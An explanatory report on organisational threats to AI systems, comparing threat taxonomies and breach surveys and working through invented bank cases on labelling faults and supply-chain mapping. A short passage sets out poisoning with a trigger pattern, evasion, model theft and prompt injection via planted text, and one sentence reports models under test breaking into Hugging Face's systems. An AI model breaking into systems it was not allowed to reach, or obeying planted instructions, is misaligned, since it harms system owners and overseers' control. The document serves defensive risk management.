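# Organisational threats to AI systems: weak engineering processes, policies and supplier chains

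## What counts as an organisational threat to an AI system

An organisational threat to an AI system is a way that an organisation's processes, policies, staffing or supplier relations can harm the system. For example, an engineer may edit a training script without a colleague reviewing the change, a company may buy data from a firm whose methods it has never examined, or a password may keep working after the employee who held it has left. Any of these can lead to wrong outputs, an outage or a leak, even if no one attacks the model. Much AI security research deals with deliberate attacks, which work differently and need different remedies, although an attacker may well get in through an organisational gap.

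### The lifecycle and the basic terms

Most AI systems today use machine learning. Developers feed a program examples instead of writing out rules for the task, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The result is a model, which usually sits inside a good deal of ordinary software.

The machine-learning lifecycle runs from collecting data through training, testing and release to maintenance and retirement, though publications divide it differently. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists twelve stages, starting with the choice of a business goal. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) lists five: data collection, dataset construction, model learning, deployment and additional learning. Additional learning matters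 because developers often retrain a model after release, and a mistake in the new data can spoil a system that has worked for years. Because different people may handle different stages, a fault that enters during data collection may go unnoticed until customers are using the system.

Kawamoto and colleagues take their vocabulary from the ISO/IEC 27000 series, a family of international standards on information security. An asset is anything that has value to the organisation and so needs protection, such as a dataset, a model or a process. A threat is a potential cause of harm to assets or to the organisation. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. On this definition, a vulnerability does no damage by itself, but a fraud-detection model that nobody updates gets worse as customers change their habits. For AI systems, it therefore makes sense for the term to also cover weaknesses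 that can cause failure without an attacker. A safeguard, which security standards call a "control", is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure.

### Technical attacks, for contrast

A technical attack is a deliberate act that exploits the model, its data or its inputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. ENISA gives the example of an attacker who slips a picture with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" into the training data of a surveillance camera. The attacker later wears the pattern on a T-shirt and walks past the camera with a gun without setting off an alarm.

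An evasion attack misleads a model by altering its inputs while leaving the model itself unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Model theft means copying a model, either by breaking into where it is stored or by sending it many queries and reproducing it from the answers. The thief can then test misleading inputs on the copy without anyone noticing, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a continuously updated guide by more than 170 authors under the software-security organisation OWASP. Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model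 will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may carry them out.

### Three families of organisational threat

One family of organisational threats arises from engineering processes, the ways people gather and label data, change code, and test, release and maintain systems. ENISA describes teams that do not check the quality of their data, leave design choices undocumented, or provide too little computing power for an application that must respond in real time. Its follow-up report, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), adds unprotected sensitive data on test machines.

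Policies are the rules on matters such as access, data use and incident reporting, together with the staffing and training that put those rules into practice. A policy can be missing, bad, or good but ignored. The 2020 report describes bad data governance policies, which set no numerical targets for data quality and which nobody revises after a failure. The 2021 report describes project teams that ignore a rule requiring them to report security incidents.

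The value chain consists of all the organisations that contribute data, labour, models, software, computing or services to an AI system. A dependency is anything the system needs from them to work. According to ENISA, suppliers can go down, break a service agreement, mishandle personal data or become impossible to replace. How exposed a company is to organisational threats depends on how it gets its model. A firm that rents access to a hosted model has no training process of its own that could go wrong. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, it is still responsible for its application, its prompts, the permissions it grants and its monitoring, and it relies on the supplier for the rest. A firm that trains its own model is also responsible for the training data, the evaluation and the decision to release.

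Unlike a technical attack, an organisational threat does not need an adversary, though an adversary may take advantage of it. Evasion attacks, for example, work because of how models learn, and even a careful organisation faces them. Kawamoto and colleagues note that no known learning algorithm yields models that behave correctly on every misleading input. An organisational fault lies instead in a decision, an omission or a handover, and it need not be any one person's error. *T 0.18 Bad Planning or Lack of Adaptation*, an entry in the threat catalogue of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes processes in which people carry out every step correctly but damage still follows because the process as a whole is badly designed. It also mentions tasks that nobody clearly owns.

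Who can fix a weakness depends on where it lies. Defences against evasion attacks require machine-learning specialists, and some remain research problems. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a study of the AI supply chain, makes a similar distinction. It says that existing methods should handle the classical weaknesses of IT systems, while AI-specific attacks require new countermeasures in addition to existing methods. Many organisational weaknesses have remedies familiar to auditors. The obstacle is more often a lack of authority, since a data scientist cannot rewrite a supplier's contract or order another department to review its code.

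People also look for organisational faults and technical weaknesses in different ways. Testers look for technical weaknesses by attacking the model and watching what it does. Such a test may reveal the symptom of an organisational fault, but to find the cause, somebody has to read contracts, change logs and access lists, and ask staff what they remember. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a small change to a model, a prompt or a data source can invalidate earlier evidence, so a company with no process for noticing changes cannot tell whether last month's test results still hold.

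### One missed fraud, three possible causes

An invented bank screens card payments with a fraud-detection model. Thieves test a stolen card with three tiny purchases, then make one large purchase at an electronics shop. A good training set for this bank would contain about 1,000 past cases of this pattern. The bank finds that the model is letting the pattern through, but nobody could tell why from the customers' complaints alone.

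Perhaps the thieves crafted their inputs by trying hundreds of payment sequences and noting which ones the bank declined. They discovered that the routine passes if they spread the tiny purchases over two days and put a grocery bill in between. All 1,000 cases are in the training data with correct labels, and the model still catches the routine when it is not disguised. The remedy is technical, and vetting suppliers would not help. The bank can add disguised sequences to the training data, watch for long series of probing payments, and reveal as little as possible about how the model scores payments. ENISA recommends such measures but cautions that attackers often need very little information.

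The bank may instead have bought its training data from a broker that nobody vetted. The broker collected its records from supermarkets and petrol stations, so the 1,000 cases are absent. The model has missed the routine since its first day, and the bank noticed only when thefts increased. Training the model against disguised sequences won't help, because it has never seen the undisguised one. The bank has to find out how the broker gathers its data, compare that data with its own payments, write coverage and quality into the contract, and obtain the missing cases before it retrains the model.

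In the remaining version, an engineer tidied up the script that turns customer disputes into labels. Before the edit, a disputed payment counted as fraud. Afterwards, it counted as legitimate if the bank had settled the dispute within thirty days, which relabelled 900 of the 1,000 cases. Nobody reviewed the edit, and at the next retraining the model learned that the routine was normal behaviour. The bank can identify this cause because performance dropped on a particular date and the previous version of the model still catches the fraud. It must restore the labels before retraining, because retraining on the altered labels would reproduce the fault. From then on, it must require a second person to approve each change to the labelling code, with a count of the labels before and after.

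If a bank looked only for attackers, it would pay for disguised training sequences in all three situations, and the fraud would continue in two of them.

### How ENISA and its successors sorted the same items

If the engineer had changed the labels on purpose, the same edit would have been a poisoning attack. ENISA faced this problem in 2020, when it sorted 74 threats to AI systems into eight categories: nefarious activity and abuse; eavesdropping, interception and hijacking; physical attacks; unintentional damage; failures or malfunctions; outages; disasters; and legal threats. Some threats appear in several categories because they can be deliberate or accidental. For example, "Label manipulation or weak labelling" appears under nefarious activity, unintentional damage, and failures or malfunctions.

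Organisational items appear throughout that list. Weak data governance policies, missing documentation and the failure of a third-party provider come under failures or malfunctions. The legal category includes the outright lack of data governance policies, breaches of service agreements, and vendor lock-in (reliance on one supplier with no realistic alternative). ENISA defined legal threats as legal actions by third parties, which doesn't cover vendor lock-in, and it conceded that lock-in might not be a cybersecurity threat at all.

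ENISA counts bad policies as threats because it treats policies as assets. It first drew up an inventory of assets, including people, processes and data governance policies, and then asked how each one might fail.

A year later, ENISA's 2021 report rearranged the material into six main threats and seven sub-threats, many of them attacks, and a separate list of the vulnerabilities behind them. Most organisational items moved to the list of vulnerabilities: no process for keeping components secure, low awareness of cybersecurity, unreliable sources of labels, and a contract with a poorly secured third party.

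This arrangement showed that one weakness can lead to many threats, which the longer list had obscured. ENISA linked poor management of access rights to poisoning, the probing of a model through its answers, disclosure, compromised components and human error. It linked poorly secured contractors to compromised components and malfunction. The separation of weaknesses from threats was still incomplete, since human error and the failure to report an incident remained among the sub-threats.

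Both reports appeared before prompt injection had a name. The main current classifications focus more on the attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by where they strike (during development, through the model's inputs, or elsewhere in the running system) and by whether the attacker wants to disclose, deceive or disrupt. It lists governance and supply-chain management as safeguards, so an unvetted supplier counts as a missing safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues include a supply-chain category, but it covers attacks in which somebody poisons a model or data that others will use. They explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

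| Item | ENISA, 2020 | ENISA, 2021 | OWASP AI Exchange | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in training data | Threat, in three categories | Deliberate relabelling is a threat; unreliable label sources are a vulnerability | Poisoning is a threat; data quality control is a safeguard | In scope only as a deliberate attack |
| Poorly secured or unreliable supplier | Several threats, including provider failure and breach of a service agreement | Vulnerability | Corrupted supplies are a threat; supply-chain management is a safeguard | In scope only if an attacker poisons the data or model |
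| Missing documentation | Threat | Vulnerability | Documentation is part of organising security | Out of scope |

Not all work on AI threats focuses on attackers. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises MITRE ATLAS, a well-known catalogue of attack techniques against AI, for largely leaving out failures that involve no adversary. Huwyler's taxonomy has nine domains, including unreliable outputs and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. But the domains mostly describe the symptoms of failures, so organisational causes are scattered across them. The taxonomy classes unapproved use of AI tools by staff as misuse and a change in an upstream data feed as drift, and it again uses "supply chain" to mean attacks. Huwyler assigned 7 of 133 incidents from 2025 (5%) to the supply chain, but that figure cannot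 be used to estimate the share of incidents with an organisational cause.

### Threat or vulnerability?

Many security specialists would object to the phrase "organisational threat". They would call a missing review procedure a vulnerability, and the person or event that causes harm through it the threat. ISO/IEC's international standard on managing information security risks, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), supports this distinction, since it associates risk with the potential for threats to exploit vulnerabilities.

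A threat does not have to be malicious. ISO/IEC recognises unintentional human sources of risk, and ENISA counted insiders who corrupt a dataset by accident among its threat actors. An engineer who makes a mistake can therefore be a threat in the strict sense. The disagreement is over whether a standing condition, such as the absence of a review, can also be one.

BSI, the German agency, has classed organisational shortcomings both as vulnerabilities and as threats. *Glossary and definition of terms*, part of its IT-Grundschutz method for securing organisations, defines a basic threat as an event or condition that involves a risk of damage, and gives organisational shortcomings as an example of vulnerabilities. *S 1.0 Security management*, a module of the same method, has "Organisational Shortcomings" as a heading in its list of typical threats, and the first entry is inadequate security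 management. Slides from OWASP Frankfurt reproduce the agency's 47 elementary threats, which include poor planning, the failure of service providers and products from an unreliable source, as well as fire and theft.

The strict usage makes risk easier to calculate. An assessor lists the events and the weaknesses, links them, and estimates how likely each combination is. Weaknesses with many links get priority, and nothing is counted twice, whereas ENISA's 2020 list includes weak labelling three times. The strict usage also separates an organisation's own weaknesses, which it can remove, from events such as theft and floods, which it can only prepare for.

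The broad usage helps people notice weaknesses that don't involve an attacker. A manager who asks who might attack the bank will miss the unreviewed labelling script. If the threat register has a line for unreviewed changes, the script gets an owner and a deadline. But the broad usage also makes the list vaguer, because it includes bad habits alongside events such as burglaries, and nobody can say how likely a habit is to "happen".

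The broad usage is probably the better starting point for someone whose job is to find such weaknesses, provided that each entry can be restated in the strict usage. ISO/IEC's "risk scenario", a chain of events leading from a first cause to an unwanted consequence, provides a format for this. In the bank's case, an engineer changes the labelling script by mistake, the mistake stays in because no rule requires a review, and the model learns that a common fraud is normal. The scenario includes the event, the vulnerability and the harm, so it matters much less which word is used as the heading.

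Many real cases need the longer form because they combine an attacker with a weak process. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how conventional vulnerabilities can let an attacker in to manipulate a model, and how a model's weaknesses can make a conventional breach worse. Attackers were behind the compromises of LiteLLM, a software package through which applications call language models, and the compromises spread through a dependency. A misunderstanding between two firms was enough to cause the misconfigured test environment of 2026. The invented bank would also have faced both an attacker and a weak process if the thieves had bribed someone at the broker to delete the 1,000 cases. That would have been a poisoning attack, and the bank's best chance of noticing it would have been the check it never made on its supplier.

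## How much harm organisational weaknesses cause

Nobody has measured how much of the harm to AI systems comes from organisational weaknesses. Companies still have to decide how to divide spending between, for example, tidying up access rights and testing whether someone can trick the model. They can draw on a few small studies of practitioners, one large study of developers' discussions and some commercial surveys of data breaches. These suggest that organisational weaknesses play a part in more known incidents than attacks on models do, but they are much less informative about which does more damage.

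### The case for each priority

Most known breaches begin in ordinary ways. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecoms company's annual report on data breaches, examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of them, and a third party such as a supplier was involved in 48%, according to Verizon's accompanying press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026). Many breaches don't need an attacker. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*, which covers a 2026 survey by the technology company IBM, attributes 23% of breaches to human error and 22% to IT failure.

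These figures cover organisations in general, but AI systems run on the same servers and depend on the same passwords and suppliers. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of incidents targeting AI were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. Security teams know how to fix most such weaknesses, and the same fixes make the model harder to attack, for example by restricting access to training data that an attacker could poison.

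One argument for giving priority to attacks on models is that breach counts miss some of them. In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs private training data from the model's answers. This can look like ordinary use in the logs, so a company that isn't looking for it will record nothing. Even careful organisations also face evasion attacks, because good management doesn't make a model robust. Attacks on models may also do more damage. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), model inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive AI incidents, with average losses of $6.07 million and $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

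The main uncertainty is how many attacks on models go unnoticed. If few do, the breach counts are a fair guide and ordinary weaknesses deserve most of the money, but if many do, the counts mostly reflect what companies can detect.

### What practitioners have reported

The first study to ask companies about this mainly covered their fears. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. At each organisation, the team spoke to a developer who built models and to someone responsible for security, though in some cases one person did both jobs. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies.

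Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and worried more about fraudulent emails and malware. The researchers' list of threats contained only attacks, so nobody could choose an organisational weakness such as an unreviewed change or a careless contractor. The study therefore can't rank organisational weaknesses against attacks, but it does show that many companies in 2020 would have struggled to notice an attack on a model.

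For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, whom they found through their own contacts and online communities. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers judged that only five of the 24 descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, which involved image recognition in autonomous vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Of the other descriptions, six concerned data breaches, four concerned ordinary security incidents such as hijacked computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

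In one of the poisoning cases, employees of a partner firm who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Another respondent had seen a model get worse in a way that resembled poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Before naming any attacks, the researchers had also asked respondents for their most pressing security challenges. They counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems and 20 of organisational difficulties, such as convincing managers that a risk exists.

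The latest survey of this kind is too small to show whether things have changed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The answers contained no evidence that companies' policies follow good basic practice against attacks on machine learning, but 12 people are too few to show that the policies are bad.

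They also found that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning itself made no clear difference. Grosse and colleagues had likewise found more concern among people who already knew about such attacks. A survey of security staff may therefore make the threat look worse than a survey of data scientists at the same companies would.

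In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, which first appeared in December 2025, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what developers discuss without prompting from researchers. They gathered posts from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. They used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 posts about security, then read and coded a sample of 753. They counted 945 mentions of problems in systems and software, 339 in external tools and services, 164 in models and 77 in data.

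Models and data account for 16% of the mentions. The total includes 325 software mentions of incompatible files, frameworks or packages, which many teams would treat as ordinary bugs rather than security problems. Without those, the share for models and data rises to 20%. Not every software problem is organisational, since a coding mistake can slip past careful reviewers. The problems in the 182 mentions of insecure deployment are closer to being organisational. In one discussion, a developer reported that users of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet by copying a start-up option without understanding it.

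The same study also supports the opposite priority. The researchers found 658 mentions of solutions for software and external tools, but only 33 for models and six for data. Developers who did notice a weakness in a model often worked around it, for instance by rewording the prompt. The study covers only open-source projects, and a post about a problem doesn't show that the problem did any harm.

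### What the breach surveys can show

IBM's annual surveys come closer to measuring harm, because every organisation in them has suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM pays for the work, analyses the results and publishes them. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon carried out 3,470 interviews with executives, IT staff, security specialists and others who knew about the breaches at 600 organisations. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade-publication analysis, reports that the 2026 edition draws on 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations. It also notes that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

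| Share of breached organisations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls (only those with an AI breach) | 97% | 92% |
| Had no AI policy in place | 63% | 68% |
| – of which: no policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| – of which: policy still in development | 22% | 33% |

The 97% figure comes from about 78 organisations. It also needs a comparison, because it would mean little if nearly all organisations lacked access controls. In the 2026 survey, 40% of all the breached organisations had access controls on their AI models and data, but at most 8% of those with an AI breach had proper ones. This large gap doesn't prove that missing controls caused the breaches. People whose AI system has just been breached are likely to judge their controls inadequate, and organisations with good access controls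 probably do other things well too. Ponemon also interviewed only organisations that had been breached.

The policy figures are harder to interpret. More organisations lacked a finished policy in 2026 because more were still writing one, while fewer had not started. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the change may not reflect what happened at any particular company. The 2025 report also states that 87% had no policies or processes to reduce AI risk, which is difficult to reconcile with the 63% figure.

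IBM acknowledges that its sample is not a statistical one, so nobody can calculate margins of error. The researchers believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, and they say they did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part.

Supply-chain compromise tops the 2025 report's list of AI incidents, at 30%. None of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had picked it as their main worry. But the list splits attacks on models into four categories: model inversion (24%), evasion (21%), prompt injection (17%) and poisoning (15%). Respondents could choose more than one, so the share that suffered at least one of these four could be anything from 24% to 77%. The list therefore doesn't show whether supply-chain compromise was more common than attacks on models.

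In 2026, IBM concluded that many AI breaches came from structural weaknesses in companies' systems rather than flaws in a particular model. ComplexDiscovery replied that the two costliest types of incident, model inversion and prompt injection, both target the model itself. But misconfigured cloud services cost $5.25 million on average, more than evasion attacks, also a type of attack on the model, at $4.72 million. Compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins cost $4.37 million.

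### Why the counts mislead

The law often requires organisations to report a leak of customer records, but they can usually keep quiet about a model that has been making bad decisions. IBM's survey counts an incident as a breach only if somebody's records or other confidential data were at risk, so it would omit the invented bank whose engineer relabelled 900 fraud cases and the bank where thieves had learned to evade the model. Public catalogues of software flaws also have gaps. Only 320 of the 312,868 posts that Nguyen and colleagues collected referred to an entry in the main catalogue, and new entries can take more than a year to appear.

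Many attacks on models probably go undetected. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to them. In IBM's 2025 survey, 13% of the breached organisations knew that their breach had involved an AI security incident, and another 8% did not know whether it had. Organisational faults can stay hidden too, but an unreviewed change usually leaves a trace in a log, while a carefully disguised query may look normal.

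Many incidents also have several causes. People contributed to 62% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and third parties were involved in 48%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). These shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the breaches involved both. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Accounts by OpenAI and SC Media (2026) indicate that a previously unknown software flaw and exposed credentials both contributed, so a count that assigned one cause to each incident would omit one of them.

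### A hundred incidents, counted in different ways

Suppose a regulator has complete files on 100 incidents involving AI systems:

| | Attack on the model | No attack on the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak process | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| No weak process | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The share of incidents attributed to organisational weaknesses depends on how analysts count the 30 mixed cases, which involved both a weak process and an attack on the model. The organisational share is 70% with the mixed cases and 40% without them, while the share for attacks on models is 50% with them and 20% without. A company that sells access-management software could truthfully advertise 70% for organisational weaknesses against 20% for attacks on models, and a company that sells model testing could advertise 50% for attacks on models against 40% for organisational weaknesses.

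Real files are less complete. Suppose investigators recognise only 20 of the 50 attacks on models: 12 of the 30 that also involved a weak process, and 8 of the 20 that did not. The 12 unrecognised attacks on well-run organisations never reach the regulator, because nothing else looked wrong. Investigators record the 18 unrecognised attacks that involved a weak process as process failures. The regulator then has 88 files. A weak process appears in 80% of them and an attack on a model in 23%, although the true figure for attacks is still 50%.

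For setting a budget, it is more useful to know how many incidents each measure would prevent. If the 30 mixed cases needed both a weak process and an attack, removing either would have prevented them. Perfect processes would then prevent 70 incidents, and perfect model defences would prevent 50. Both totals include the mixed cases, so the choice depends on the 40 incidents that only better processes would stop and the 20 that only better model defences would stop. If the two measures cost the same, model defences should come first only if those 20 incidents do, on average, more than twice as much damage as the 40.

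IBM's 2026 averages don't show a difference that large. Model inversion, the most expensive type, cost 39% more than compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins. However, the survey covered only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so it could not have included a rare catastrophe. Perfect defences are also unrealistic, especially for models, for which developers have found few solutions.

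For most organisations, this favours starting with ordinary weaknesses, but how they should divide their budget depends on who can reach the model and its data. Among respondents who told Grosse and colleagues that poisoning was irrelevant to them, the most common reason was that outsiders had no access to their training data. A factory that uses its own sensor readings to predict when its machines need servicing can reasonably spend most of its budget on managing access rights, changes and suppliers. A company whose assistant reads emails from strangers is exposed to prompt injection however well it manages its staff, so it should pay for attack testing from the start. Even the factory should pay for some attack testing. In IBM's 2025 survey, more than three-quarters of the breached organisations did none, so they could not easily tell whether they had recorded few attacks because few had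 occurred or because they had missed them.

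## Mapping the value chain and assigning responsibility

To tackle ordinary weaknesses first, a company has to know which firms its AI system depends on. Many companies know this only in part. *Securing the AI Supply Chain: Risks, Realities and Resilience* (Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) drew on a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations who were about to attend a workshop on the subject. In the survey, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. That is only about 14 people, but they were interested enough in the problem to come to a workshop, so other companies may well know less.

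A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant on its website that answers questions about cards and fees and can freeze a lost card. The assistant uses an AI laboratory's language model, which runs in a cloud company's data centres. A contractor fine-tuned the model (trained it further for this particular job) on 20,000 of the bank's past customer conversations. Another firm labelled those conversations, marking which answers were correct. Open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, connects the model to the bank's own systems. The bank needs a map of these components and suppliers that shows who is responsible for what.

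### Drawing the map in five steps

The bank begins by listing the components. The easiest way is to follow a customer's question from the website to the answer, write down everything that handles it, and then ask how each of those things was made. The list will include the connecting software, the cloud and the model, as well as the conversations, labels and labelling instructions used to make the model. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has four headings that make a useful checklist: data, model, application and infrastructure.

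Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the chain can differ from one request to the next, so one question isn't enough to map it. A question in Polish might go through a translation service that a question in English would not. The bank should also compare its list with its invoices and outgoing network traffic logs, which may reveal forgotten services.

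Next, the bank names the supplier of each component and that supplier's own suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to identify subcontractors, distributors and manufacturers as well as direct suppliers. The bank will have to ask for most of this information, because public sources help mainly with the largest firms. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Starting from 36 large model developers, they mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations. The bank could look up the laboratory's cloud and data suppliers there, but it would probably not find a small labelling firm, and the researchers note that public documents omit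 private deals. If the bank can't identify a supplier, it should write "unknown", because an empty cell looks as if there were no supplier.

The third step is to record what each supplier can change without telling the bank. This requires reading the contract and asking an engineer, since the engineer's account often differs from the contract. The laboratory's terms may allow it to change the model at any time, while its service lets customers keep using one version until the laboratory retires it. Suppliers can also change things without issuing a new version, such as a safety filter, the country where they store data, or the people who do the labelling.

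For each component, the bank then names the person who checks it and describes the check. An entry such as "The bank's AI engineer runs 300 test questions on each model the contractor delivers" is specific enough for the map, but "The contractor is responsible for quality" is too vague.

Finally, the bank records whom the supplier must alert at the bank when the component fails, and whom the bank must alert at the supplier and among its own staff. These contacts must be reachable at weekends, so a shared mailbox is enough only if someone reads it then.

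### The bank's map and its two gaps

| Component or connection | Supplier and its own suppliers | What can change without notice | Who checks it | Who must be told of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Laboratory; its data suppliers are unknown | Safety filters; the model too, unless the bank fixes the version | Bank's AI engineer | Laboratory's support desk; bank's duty manager |
| Hosting | Cloud company; its chip and data-centre suppliers | Server software | Bank's cloud administrator | Cloud company's support desk; bank's duty manager |
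| Fine-tuning | Contractor; it uses the labelling firm | Staff, training settings, choice of labelling firm | Bank's AI engineer, at delivery | Contractor's project lead; bank's AI engineer |
| Labels | Labelling firm; its freelancers | Who does the labelling and how they read the instructions | Nobody compares the labels with the bank's current rules | Contractor, which has no duty to pass the news on |
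| Connecting software | Volunteer maintainers; about 40 other packages | Anything, in a new release | Bank's application engineer | Maintainers, through their public website; bank's duty manager |
| Model and connecting software working together | No single supplier | The format of the messages between them | Nobody | Nobody |

The first gap is that no one checks the labels against the bank's current rules. When the labelling firm's freelancers marked the answers, customers had 60 days to claim back a wrongly charged fee, so they marked answers with that figure as correct. The bank has since cut the limit to 30 days. The labelling firm checks that two freelancers agree on each label, and the contractor checks that the model gives the answers marked as correct. The bank knows the current rule but has never seen the labels. Both checks pass, but the assistant gives customers the wrong deadline.

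The second gap lies between the model and the connecting software. A customer asks the assistant to freeze a card for 24 hours, and the model sends a request with the right duration. But the laboratory has renamed the field that contains the duration, so the connecting software ignores it and freezes the card indefinitely. The laboratory's tests show that the model's request was correct. The maintainers' tests miss the fault because they still use the old format, and the contractor's job ended at delivery.

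A map with one row per component would have missed this gap, since each component has someone to check it. The map therefore also needs a row for each connection between two suppliers' work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how a risk can come from the way technologies interact, even if no supplier made a bad decision, and may appear only when the customer starts using the system.

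### What a bill of materials adds

Suppliers can provide part of the map as a bill of materials, a list of components that a computer can search. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes an ordinary software bill of materials as a nested inventory, which lists the packages in a program and the packages inside those. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a company can search its lists for the systems that contain that package. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published in July 2026 to replace US guidance from 2021.

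The bank could learn from an ordinary list which version of the connecting software it runs, but nothing about the 20,000 conversations. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cybersecurity agencies, published guidance in May on what a list for an AI system should add. The guidance covers seven groups of information: the list itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance.

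The entries on models differ most from an ordinary list. They include the model's lineage (the earlier models that its developers fine-tuned or copied knowledge from) and the companies involved at each stage of training. They also include a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. For the whole system, the list describes how data moves between components and to outside services, and can link to documents on whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve its models.

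The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source of training data, its exact version, where it came from and how developers processed it. The record should also cover fine-tuning and validation data. If the labelling firm admitted that one batch of 2,000 conversations was faulty, the bank could use the record to find out which versions of its assistant had been trained on that batch.

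A bill of materials still leaves out much of what the bank needs. It can list who labelled the conversations and which laboratory produced the model, but not whether the labels match the bank's current rules or who at the bank should read the laboratory's notices. It also describes the system at only one moment. The laboratory could change the hosted model while the bank's list stayed the same, and the bank can't check by calculating the hash itself because it never receives the model file. A digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete.

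Suppliers may also be unable to fill in the list. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent, and 40% of publishers and 45% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always hindered this work, while few blamed trade secrets.

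Only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. If so, documentation is worse than the results indicate. The survey covers models that anyone can download, and a commercial laboratory may keep better records than a volunteer but have stronger reasons to withhold them.

The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both now cover AI. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to use CycloneDX for AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how an open-source community extended SPDX. The choice of format matters less than whether the bank's security tools can read the file. The G7 agencies call the list "not sufficient" on its own and want companies to connect it to tools that scan for known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's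 *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The security company ReversingLabs quotes Allan Friedman, a specialist in software bills of materials, who argues that fields such as "security controls" need more standardisation before companies can fill them in consistently. A buyer should therefore say exactly what information it wants. The bank could ask the contractor for the base model's version, the date and settings of each fine-tuning run, the source of every dataset, and the name of every firm that labelled the data.

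### How responsibility gets lost between firms

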